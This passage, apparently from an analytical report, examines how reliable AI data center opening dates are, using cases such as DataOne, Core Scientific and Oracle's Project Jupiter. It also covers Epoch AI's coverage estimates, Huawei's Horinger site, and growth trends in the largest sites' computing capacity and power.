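"Ahead of schedule" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to planned capacity rather than operating capacity. OpenAI used the phrase in September 2025 for Stargate, its $500 billion data center program with Oracle and the Japanese company SoftBank. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US*, reports that five new sites had brought planned capacity to nearly 7 GW, out of 10 GW planned by the end of 2028. By Epoch AI's dates, the first Abilene building, with about 0.1 GW of IT power, started operating the same week as OpenAI's statement.

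### Nebius and DataOne in New Jersey

The AI cloud company Nebius hired DataOne, a developer that had not built a data center in the United States before, to build a 300 MW campus in New Jersey. DataOne planned to build unusually fast by using precast concrete and prefabricated equipment. The dates below come from Knuhtsen and colleagues, who compared the companies' statements with satellite images.

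| Date | Company's promise or statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September, 100 MW by the end of the year | None yet |
| June 2025 | Delivery moved to August | The company's own admission |
| September 2025 | 50 MW building about to be delivered | Chillers for only 25 MW going onto the roof |
| October 2025 | No new date | Chillers for 25 MW installed |
| 15 December 2025 | 100 MW still due within about two weeks | Second set of chillers still being installed |
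| January or February 2026 | No new date | 50 MW complete, by SemiAnalysis's estimate |

DataOne had delivered about a quarter of the promised capacity by the end of 2025, and its first 50 MW was four or five months late. An executive blamed late deliveries from a few suppliers for a two-month delay. Installing the electrical and cooling systems then took much longer than putting up the shell, so the building looked nearly finished well before it was.

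The chillers are good evidence that DataOne missed its target, because the building could not cool 100 MW of computers without them. They are weaker evidence that 25 MW was running. DataOne was still fast by industry standards, completing 50 MW in 10 or 11 months, but its original schedule left almost no time for delays.

### Core Scientific in Denton

Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that also builds AI data centers, was preparing a site in Denton, Texas, for CoreWeave. In its third-quarter 2024 results, it said it would begin delivering capacity to CoreWeave by the end of June 2025. That promise covered all of its CoreWeave sites, not just Denton.

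In its next quarterly results, Core Scientific reported a planned 70 MW expansion at Denton and problems with permits. It also had to redesign some of the infrastructure because of changes to Nvidia's GB200 systems. It now promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025. In a filing for the second quarter of 2025, it reported further delays from weather and construction. SemiAnalysis suspects that an exploding transformer also contributed, but gives no evidence.

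A satellite image from 29 October 2025 showed several Denton buildings without chillers. SemiAnalysis concluded that Core Scientific would miss the 250 MW target, and says it warned clients before CoreWeave reported its results.

That was a reasonable conclusion with only two months left, since DataOne had taken longer than that to install chillers for its second 25 MW. But SemiAnalysis doesn't say how much Core Scientific had delivered by the end of the year, so it's unclear how far the company fell short. SemiAnalysis also chose this case to illustrate its own success.

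### Oracle's campus in New Mexico

Project Jupiter is a planned campus of four large buildings in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Oracle will lease it for OpenAI from the developer STACK Infrastructure, which belongs to the investment firm Blue Owl. Cleanview has found no public plan to connect the campus to the grid, so it depends on an on-site power plant and a new gas pipeline, both of which have had trouble with permits.

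The developers originally planned two gas-turbine plants, due to operate in late 2026. Under the air-quality rules, a plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source of pollution. The applications requested limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, state regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and considered the requested limits too close to the threshold to enforce. The developers also hadn't secured all the turbines. According to one application, the turbine models would depend on "availability for purchase".

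Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it. *Oracle changes power plan for Project Jupiter data center to lower emissions* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the fuel cells would also replace the diesel generators. The new design would emit only about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but it still needs the pipeline.

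The pipeline would deliver up to 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, according to FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026). FERC is the federal agency that approves pipelines between states. One dekatherm contains about 293 kilowatt-hours of heat, so the pipeline could supply:

400,000 × 293 kWh ÷ 24 hours ≈ 4.9 GW of heat

If the fuel cells turn half of that into electricity, they would produce about 2.4 GW, close to the planned 2.45 GW. The pipeline is therefore sized to supply the whole campus.

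The contract for the Green Chile pipeline, planned for a data center in New Mexico, gave a start date of 15 August 2026. In March, the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. The federal Bureau of Land Management quickly approved the route across its own land in May, as KANW's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for NM data center* (2026) reports. But the pipeline company did not give FERC a required document on historic sites by 13 May, so it lost its chance at a faster approval process.

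These problems were already public when Oracle gave investors its date for Project Jupiter on 10 June. The trackers expected a much later opening:

| Source and date | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Oracle, 10 June 2026 | Delivery to the customer in the first half of 2027 |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues, 18 June 2026 | First power in 2029 |
| Epoch AI, 31 July 2026 | Whole campus complete at the end of 2028 |

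The two trackers disagree by more than their dates suggest, since Epoch AI projects 1,750 MW of IT power at the end of 2028 and SemiAnalysis expects none by then. Epoch AI added a year to the date in the stormwater permit because of the state of the site. Its *Satellite Explorer* describes structural work on the main buildings on 22 June, but no completed roofs. SemiAnalysis based its date mainly on the pipeline's problems.

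Later events support SemiAnalysis's focus on power. In August the pipeline company moved its start date to February 2027, and the state refused a second request to use state land. Oracle said the project "remains on schedule", according to KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026). The New Mexico Supreme Court then paused the air-permit process on 23 August (Davis, *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*, 2026) and lifted the pause on 17 September (Salas, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*, 2026).

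A week later, Oracle sent Blue Owl's subsidiary a *force majeure* notice, which a company uses to seek relief from a contract because of events outside its control. A Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026), quotes an unnamed source as saying that Oracle was responsible for securing the power and couldn't terminate the lease. The notice would let Oracle pay a lower rent for longer if the campus missed its planned 2028 opening.

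Oracle again said the project was on its "planned schedule", and Blue Owl said the notice didn't change anyone's financial commitments. Oracle also denied that it was leaving, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. These statements can all be true, because the notice covered a possible delay. But "on schedule" means little when Oracle has told investors 2027 and news outlets have reported 2028. One date may be for the first delivery and the other for the full opening.

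In October, the Santa Fe New Mexican published emails showing that independent modelling had found more pollution than the developers predicted. Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) reported that the air permit decision due in November might slip. Oracle and its partner then changed the design again to cut permitted emissions by about 35%, according to their press release (WebWire, *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases*). By 5 November, the developers had joined the state in asking for a later permit hearing, and the buildings still had no power (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*).

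Delivery in the first half of 2027 now looks very unlikely, because it would require a permit, a pipeline and a working power plant within about eight months of that request. Epoch AI's date also looks optimistic, because it assumes the whole campus will have power by the end of 2028. Epoch AI tied its projection for Meta's Hyperion site to the gas plants, and the same approach would probably work better here.

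SemiAnalysis's 2029 date is still a judgement, and some computers could be running before then. FERC's schedule gave other agencies until 3 December 2026 to make their decisions. Even if the pipeline were finished a year after the company's date of February 2027, it could deliver gas in early 2028.

### How much local opposition matters

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that local opposition rarely stops a large, well-funded project, though it can add months to permits and hearings. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed temporary bans on new data centers, and at least four Indiana counties had passed their own. SemiAnalysis was tracking only early-stage projects in those counties, so the bans didn't change its forecast for 2026.

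That argument is reasonable for 2026 but weaker for later years, when some of those early projects would have opened. Established companies can also have trouble after construction starts. The Week reports that Google had to halt work on two data centers in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review.

### Plans that changed

Some announced capacity passes to another company rather than being delayed or cancelled. When Microsoft took up the site next to Abilene that OpenAI had turned down, it kept the same developer, Crusoe, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's planned capacity fell, but the amount that will be built in Texas may not have fallen.

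MEED reports that the group halted planned Stargate data centers in the UK and Norway, but these cases are harder to classify because the report gives no dates or company statements. The projects could have been paused, cancelled or moved to other sites.

MEED also reports that in December 2025 Oracle moved several OpenAI data centers from 2027 to 2028. Oracle said at the time that none of the sites it needed to meet its contracts were delayed. Both statements could be accurate if the contracts allowed for the later dates, or if the earlier dates were internal targets. Outsiders can't tell whether Oracle missed a commitment without seeing the contracts.

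### Projects that moved quickly

Meta has put up large tents to house computers while it builds permanent buildings. In SynMax's study of projects due in 2025, a tent project opened fastest. Crews began clearing land on 27 April 2025, and the first structures were up by 22 June, eight weeks later. SynMax doesn't say when the computers started running, so outsiders can't check whether the project was the fastest to open.

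A tent saves time on the walls and roof, but its computers need as much electricity and cooling as they would in a permanent building. Some tents at Prometheus were still idle months after they looked complete.

xAI also built Colossus 2 quickly, partly by running gas turbines without waiting for permits, at some legal risk. Project Jupiter's developers applied for permits first and are still waiting for them. But Colossus 2 was still months behind the date Musk had claimed, so a project's schedule can be unreliable even when construction is fast.

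### Signs of a more reliable announcement

Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project less risky once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land control, a definite power source, and approved permits. They also look for orders for equipment with long delivery times. The rule is sensible, but they don't publish how often projects that meet it open on time.

| Sign | What an outsider can look for | Basis |
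|---|---|---|
| Visible vertical construction | Steel frames, roofs and chillers in dated images | Data on past build times |
| Land control | A deed, purchase agreement or long lease | Analysts' judgement |
| Grid or gas connection | A signed contract and the approvals to build it | Judgement, supported by cases |
| Equipment orders | Deposits or statements from suppliers | Judgement, with data on delivery times |
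| Named customer | A signed lease or a securities filing | Judgement |
| Experienced builder | Completed sites of similar size | Judgement; the data are mixed |

Vertical construction is the best-supported guide to whether an announced date is realistic, because trackers can compare a site with earlier ones at the same stage. When SynMax checked past dates against its construction records, 12 were earlier than the records suggested was possible, and developers missed 11 of them. Construction is a less useful guide when the power supply is separate from the buildings, as at Project Jupiter.

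Developers have to order equipment early. Most essential electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive, and some major manufacturers have sold their output for the next three or four years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Buyers of on-site power systems often pay 10 to 15% in advance to keep their place in the queue. A deposit is therefore stronger evidence of intent than a press release, but few developers publish their orders.

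A named customer makes construction more likely but doesn't guarantee the date. Project Jupiter has Oracle as its tenant and about $3 billion in equity from Blue Owl, so it is far more credible than Data City. Its date is still unreliable because Oracle can't use the buildings without gas. A customer's plans can also change, as OpenAI's did at Abilene.

The evidence on whether experienced developers announce more reliable schedules is less clear. DataOne and Core Scientific both set schedules that a more experienced developer might have avoided. The Information reports that executives and investors expect delays to separate the best operators from the rest. But SynMax concluded from Meta's mixed record that the construction method mattered more than the company. None of these sources compares how often new and experienced developers miss their dates.

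Once a project looks credible, an outsider can test its announced opening date by checking whether enough time remains to finish construction. Cloudburst's first 50 MW was due by the end of 2026, but work on its shell had not started by mid-June. The five buildings used to check Epoch AI's 150-day rule took a median of 231 days from roof to operation. Even if Cloudburst's roof had been finished in mid-June, it would open in early February 2027 at that pace. If work on the shell had started then and the site had opened 10 or 11 months later, as DataOne's did, the opening would fall in April or May.

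## Coverage of the world's AI computing, and forecasts built on the data

Forecasters often care more about totals and trends than about one building's opening date. They want to know, for example, how much AI computing exists, how fast the largest sites are growing and how far China is behind the United States. A database of sites can help answer these questions only if its users know how much of the world's AI computing it leaves out.

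### How Epoch AI estimates its coverage

Epoch AI adds up the computing capacity of the operational sites it tracks and divides by the capacity of all the AI chips sold worldwide:

Coverage = H100e at tracked sites ÷ H100e of all chips sold up to three months earlier

For 31 March 2026, Epoch AI compared the 5.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the sites it tracks with the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025, which gives 26%. The three-month gap allows for delivery and installation. The sales figures come from a separate dataset covering Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists that dataset's sources as earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the media.

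| Date | Sites | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | 13 | About 15% |
| 31 March 2026 | Not given | 26% |
| July 2026 | More than 60 | About 27% |
| 16 September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | About 99 | 46% (90% interval: 30 to 79%) |

The September figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the July figure comes from Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Liang also gives the sites a combined 12 million H100e, but if that were 27% of the world's total, the total would have been 44 million, more than twice what manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Either the 12 million includes sites under construction or the 27% was already out of date, so the increase between July and September may be smaller than it looks.

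Most of the database's early growth came from adding sites. The total at Epoch AI's tracked sites doubled from 2.5 million H100e in November 2025 to 5.2 million in March 2026, while the sales total used for comparison rose by about a third, from about 15 million to 20.2 million.

### Why the interval is so wide

If coverage is the same for power as for computing, the 15.7 GW at tracked sites implies about 18 GW elsewhere, with a range of 4 to 37 GW given the coverage interval of 30 to 79%.

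Random errors at individual sites can't explain a range that wide. Even if each site's computing estimate were within a factor of 1.5 only 80% of the time, the total for 40 equally large sites with independent errors would usually be within about 10% of the truth. Most of the uncertainty must come from errors that affect many sites at once, such as a wrong assumption about Google's chips, or from the sales figures. Companies often don't disclose exact sales, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

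The coverage estimate also depends on the assumed installation time. Epoch AI estimates that global computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, assuming no delay between sale and use would lower the March coverage from 26% to about 20%, and assuming a six-month delay would raise it to about 33%.

Some of Epoch AI's chip ownership figures, including those for xAI and some of those for Amazon, come from its own data center research. Epoch AI excludes these figures when it guesses which chips a site holds, to avoid checking its estimates against themselves. The coverage calculation is further protected from this circularity because it divides by manufacturers' sales to all buyers.

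A smaller problem is that the table behind Epoch AI's June chart includes a record called "TEST for cooling quantities", which duplicates Google's Omaha site. If Epoch AI counted this record towards coverage, the duplicate added only about 65,000 H100e to the 5.2 million.

### What the database leaves out

Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, so it misses many data centers below 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of computing. If the missing 18 GW were in sites of 50 MW each, there would be about 370 of them. The database also mostly excludes sites that opened before 2024, although their owners may have installed AI chips since.

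Most of the sites are in the United States. The size threshold is lower abroad, so the average American site in the database isn't comparable to the average foreign one. Sites are also easier to find if a company has announced them or a newspaper has written about them.

This selection has little effect on a list of the world's largest data centers, because very large sites are hard to overlook, but it distorts averages much more. The tracked sites' average of about 160 MW of IT power reflects Epoch AI's choice of sites and can't be taken as the size of a typical AI data center.

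The database leaves out projects that haven't started construction, so it usually extends only two or three years ahead. A project that starts construction in early 2027 and is built as fast as Colossus 2 could be among the largest in the world by mid-2028, but it would not be in the database today.

### The older database of GPU clusters

Before Epoch AI used satellite images systematically, it collected public reports of GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips on one campus). Its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) describes the method. Researchers ran Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract cluster names from the articles they found. They added entries from lists of supercomputers, then searched by hand for each cluster's chips, owner and opening date.

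That database covered an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's computing power in GPU clusters in early 2025. It now has more than 500 entries. The satellite-based hub covered about 15% with only 13 sites, which shows how concentrated the computing is.

Coverage in the older database depended heavily on how much each company disclosed. It included 43% of Meta's computing, 20% of Microsoft's and 10% of Amazon's, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Using this data to compare companies would make Meta look far larger relative to Google than it was. Satellite images reduce this bias because Google's buildings are visible even if Google says nothing about the chips inside them.

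Coverage of Chinese companies was particularly poor. Epoch AI also hid the names of Chinese clusters and rounded their figures to one significant digit, after reports that attention from American think tanks was making Chinese sources less open. The newer hub names its Chinese sites.

### Measuring Huawei's data center in Horinger

Epoch AI's most detailed study of a Chinese site is *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which uses commercial satellite images of the three zones of Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The buildings are nearly identical three-storey blocks, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers on their roofs. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips and left them out of the estimate. The cooling model gave an estimate of 286 MW of IT power for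 the four finished buildings in the other two zones.

Three of the four were running. Images showed moving cooling fans at all three and what seemed to be water vapour above the towers at one building. The fourth passed a completion check in September 2026, according to a local government notice, and Epoch AI expects it to open in late December.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 MW for the three running buildings and 216 MW once the fourth opens. The total for all four would be 286 MW, but Epoch AI allows for empty racks by multiplying each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. That share covers the whole development zone, so it may be wrong for Huawei's AI buildings. If those were full, Horinger's computing capacity would be about a third higher.

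Cottier and Bye guessed the number and type of chips at the site from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that chips took four months to go into use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, so the estimated total is roughly 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger had about 7% as much computing capacity as Colossus 2, which had 1.112 million H100e in Epoch AI's data at the time. Power accounts for more of the gap than chip efficiency does, since Colossus 2 had 5.6 times as much IT power and its chips did about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt.

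The 7% has a wide margin of error, since Horinger's interval alone allows anything from 3 to 13%. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100e, which lowers the ratio to 5.5%. The fourth Horinger building would bring it back to about 7%.

### What one site can show about China

Horinger is a good indication of how large China's leading sites are, because Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center hubs and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. One of those, Wuhu, now has a lower estimate of 53,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the other at 108,000 H100e and projects 341,000 by the third quarter of 2027.

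The study is much weaker evidence of how much AI computing China has in total, because a country with small sites could still have a lot of computing. By the study's estimate, Horinger had used only 11% of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold.

Chip sales are better evidence than the size of one campus that China is far behind in AI computing. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Together they would equal about 690,000 H100e, less than half of what Colossus 2 alone has now. This leaves out Huawei's older chips, other Chinese designs and Nvidia chips in China, so it is not a national total either.

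The gap would look much smaller if measured by power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put China's data centers at more than 24 GW, compared with 56 GW in the United States by the end of 2026. These totals cover the whole industry, including many buildings without AI chips. Everlyn and colleagues also report that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

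A search of known hubs can't rule out a larger site elsewhere. For example, Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese company Z.ai had powered up a 1 GW data center using only Chinese chips, at a location its source didn't reveal. Z.ai is unlikely to have filled the building, though. At Horinger's rate of about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip, using 1 GW of IT power would require about 665,000 chips, or four-fifths of the 812,000 that Huawei shipped in the previous year.

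### The two trend lines

Epoch AI has used its database to estimate how fast the largest data centers are growing. For each date since August 2024 it takes only the record holder, the site with more capacity than any before it. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the record, which is the same as assuming a constant percentage growth rate:

log(record capacity) = a + b × time

The record for computing capacity rose from 80,000 H100e in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. The fitted trend is 3.3-fold growth a year, or a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI mentions ten records in its text but lists nine in its table, and fitting a trend to those nine gives the same growth rate.

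Epoch AI fitted a trend to six records for IT power, which rose from 237 MW to 946 MW. The trend grew 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months (90% interval: 8 to 13 months). Computing grew faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Both samples are very small, and some records were set by a site that already held the record. To see how much errors in the data could affect the results, Epoch AI randomly changed the sizes and dates of the sites and fitted the lines again. Growth in computing then ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, and growth in power from 1.5 to 2.9 times.

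In the computing test, Epoch AI chose the record holders again after each random change. But in its later article on power, it kept them fixed, explaining that choosing them again would favour sites whose figures had happened to go up. That criticism also applies to the computing test, so the range for computing may be less reliable.

Later corrections hardly change the trend. Two of the nine computing records belonged to Meta's Prometheus. Epoch AI has since cut its estimate of that site's power in May to 368 MW, which would be about 420,000 H100e at the site's present mix of chips, so neither would still count as a record. Dropping both and adding Colossus 2's 1.11 million H100e in June gives a doubling time of 6.4 months.

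The lines have also matched later data well in the short time since Epoch AI published them. The line for computing, extended to the end of November 2026, gives about 1.43 million H100e, compared with the 1.475 million Epoch AI now lists at Colossus 2. The line for power gives about 1,400 MW, compared with 1,246 MW at the same site.

### Adding the planned sites

Epoch AI shows planned sites on both charts but doesn't use them to fit the main trend lines. The planned sites provide a forecast based on actual construction projects, and readers can compare that forecast with the extrapolated trend.

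| Planned power record (September 2026) | Projected date | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | October 2026 | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | February 2027 | 1,531 MW |
| Meta Hyperion | January 2028 | 1,676 MW |
| New Carlisle | March 2028 | 1,925 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | May 2028 | 2,263 MW |

The first two roughly follow the trend, but the three due in 2028 have only about half the power the trend implies. The trend line reaches about 3.4 GW in January 2028, twice Hyperion's projected capacity. When Epoch AI fitted a line with a bend to all eleven points, growth after the bend fell to 1.5-fold a year, or a doubling every 20 months. Epoch AI considers this at most weak evidence that growth will slow.

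That caution is reasonable, partly because the list for 2028 can't include projects that haven't started construction, while the trend line has no such limit. Some shortfall two years ahead is therefore likely even if growth continues at the same rate. However, delays can also cause a real shortfall. Epoch AI has since moved Hyperion's first phase to the end of 2028 and reduced its size, which widens the gap.

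The computing forecast has the same weakness. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend when Hyperion and the QTS site in Cedar Rapids opened. It projected 3.7 million H100e for Hyperion in January 2028, but the trend line gives about 5.2 million for that month, so the return would have been only partial even on the old schedule.

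### What a delay does to a forecast

When capacity is growing quickly, a short delay can make a forecast much too high. Suppose capacity doubles every T months and every opening slips by d months. On any given date, the world then has only the capacity that the forecaster expected d months earlier:

Actual capacity = forecast capacity ÷ 2^(d/T)

With capacity doubling every seven months, a four-month delay makes the forecast about 50% too high (2^(4/7) ≈ 1.5).

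| Delay | Factor for computing (T = 7 months) | Factor for power (T = 10 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Three of the five sites that Epoch AI expected to reach 1 GW in 2026 did so 7 to 15 weeks late. If every large site were that late, a computing forecast would be too high by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.4.

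The formula also shows that errors in dates and sizes have about the same effect. Epoch AI expects its date for a record-setting site to be within three months of the actual date about 80% of the time. At a doubling time of seven months, a three-month error is equivalent to a factor of 1.35 in capacity, close to the factor of 1.3 that Epoch AI allows for error in its computing estimate.

If every data center opens late by the same amount of time, capacity arrives later but grows at the same rate. Growth slows only if the delays get longer over time.

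The formula works for a smooth total but not for a single site, where capacity arrives in large steps. Colossus 2 had only a third of its predicted power at the end of February 2026 but reached 1 GW less than four months later. A delay at one site lowers a record only until another site takes the lead.

### Comparing sites with chip sales

Researchers can also measure growth from chip sales, without having to find the buildings. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You of Epoch AI measures the chips sold each quarter, while in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson measures the total capacity available.

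| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Largest site's computing capacity, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Largest site's IT power, since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Total computing capacity of chips, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Computing capacity of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |

The two seven-month figures match partly by chance, because they cover different periods. Emberson's figure includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Since 2024 the largest site seems to have grown faster than chip sales, which would mean companies are concentrating more of their chips in one place. But the growth range for the largest site, 2.3 to 5.1, includes the 2.5 for sales, so the difference could be noise.

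Sales data are better for estimating the world total, since they include chips in small, foreign and unknown data centers. They also don't change when a tracker finds more sites. Site data show where the chips are and when they start running, and construction helps show what is coming in the next two or three years. A forecaster with only sales figures would not notice if chips were in storage, waiting for a building to get power.

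### Why a data center is not a training run

People often use the largest data center as a guide to the largest possible training run, but the two can differ in either direction.

A training run may use much less than a whole site, since several companies can share a site, as at Colossus 2. The buildings that Epoch AI counts as one data center may also not be networked together, and even if they are, they may not run as a single cluster.

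Many of the chips are also used to answer users' questions instead of training new models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, and sources told Bloomberg that the company has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026). At the performance Epoch AI assumes for this chip at Horinger, they would add about 78,000 H100e, nearly as much as Horinger has now.

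A training run can also use more than one site if fast networks link them. Epoch AI says this is uncommon, and that companies have demonstrated it only below the scale of the largest runs. Linking sites may become more necessary. Epoch AI extrapolated that the largest run would use 2.5 million H100e in late 2027, but its June 2026 projections give the largest site only 2 million at the start of November 2027. A company that wanted to train on that scale would have to link several sites or wait for a larger one to open.
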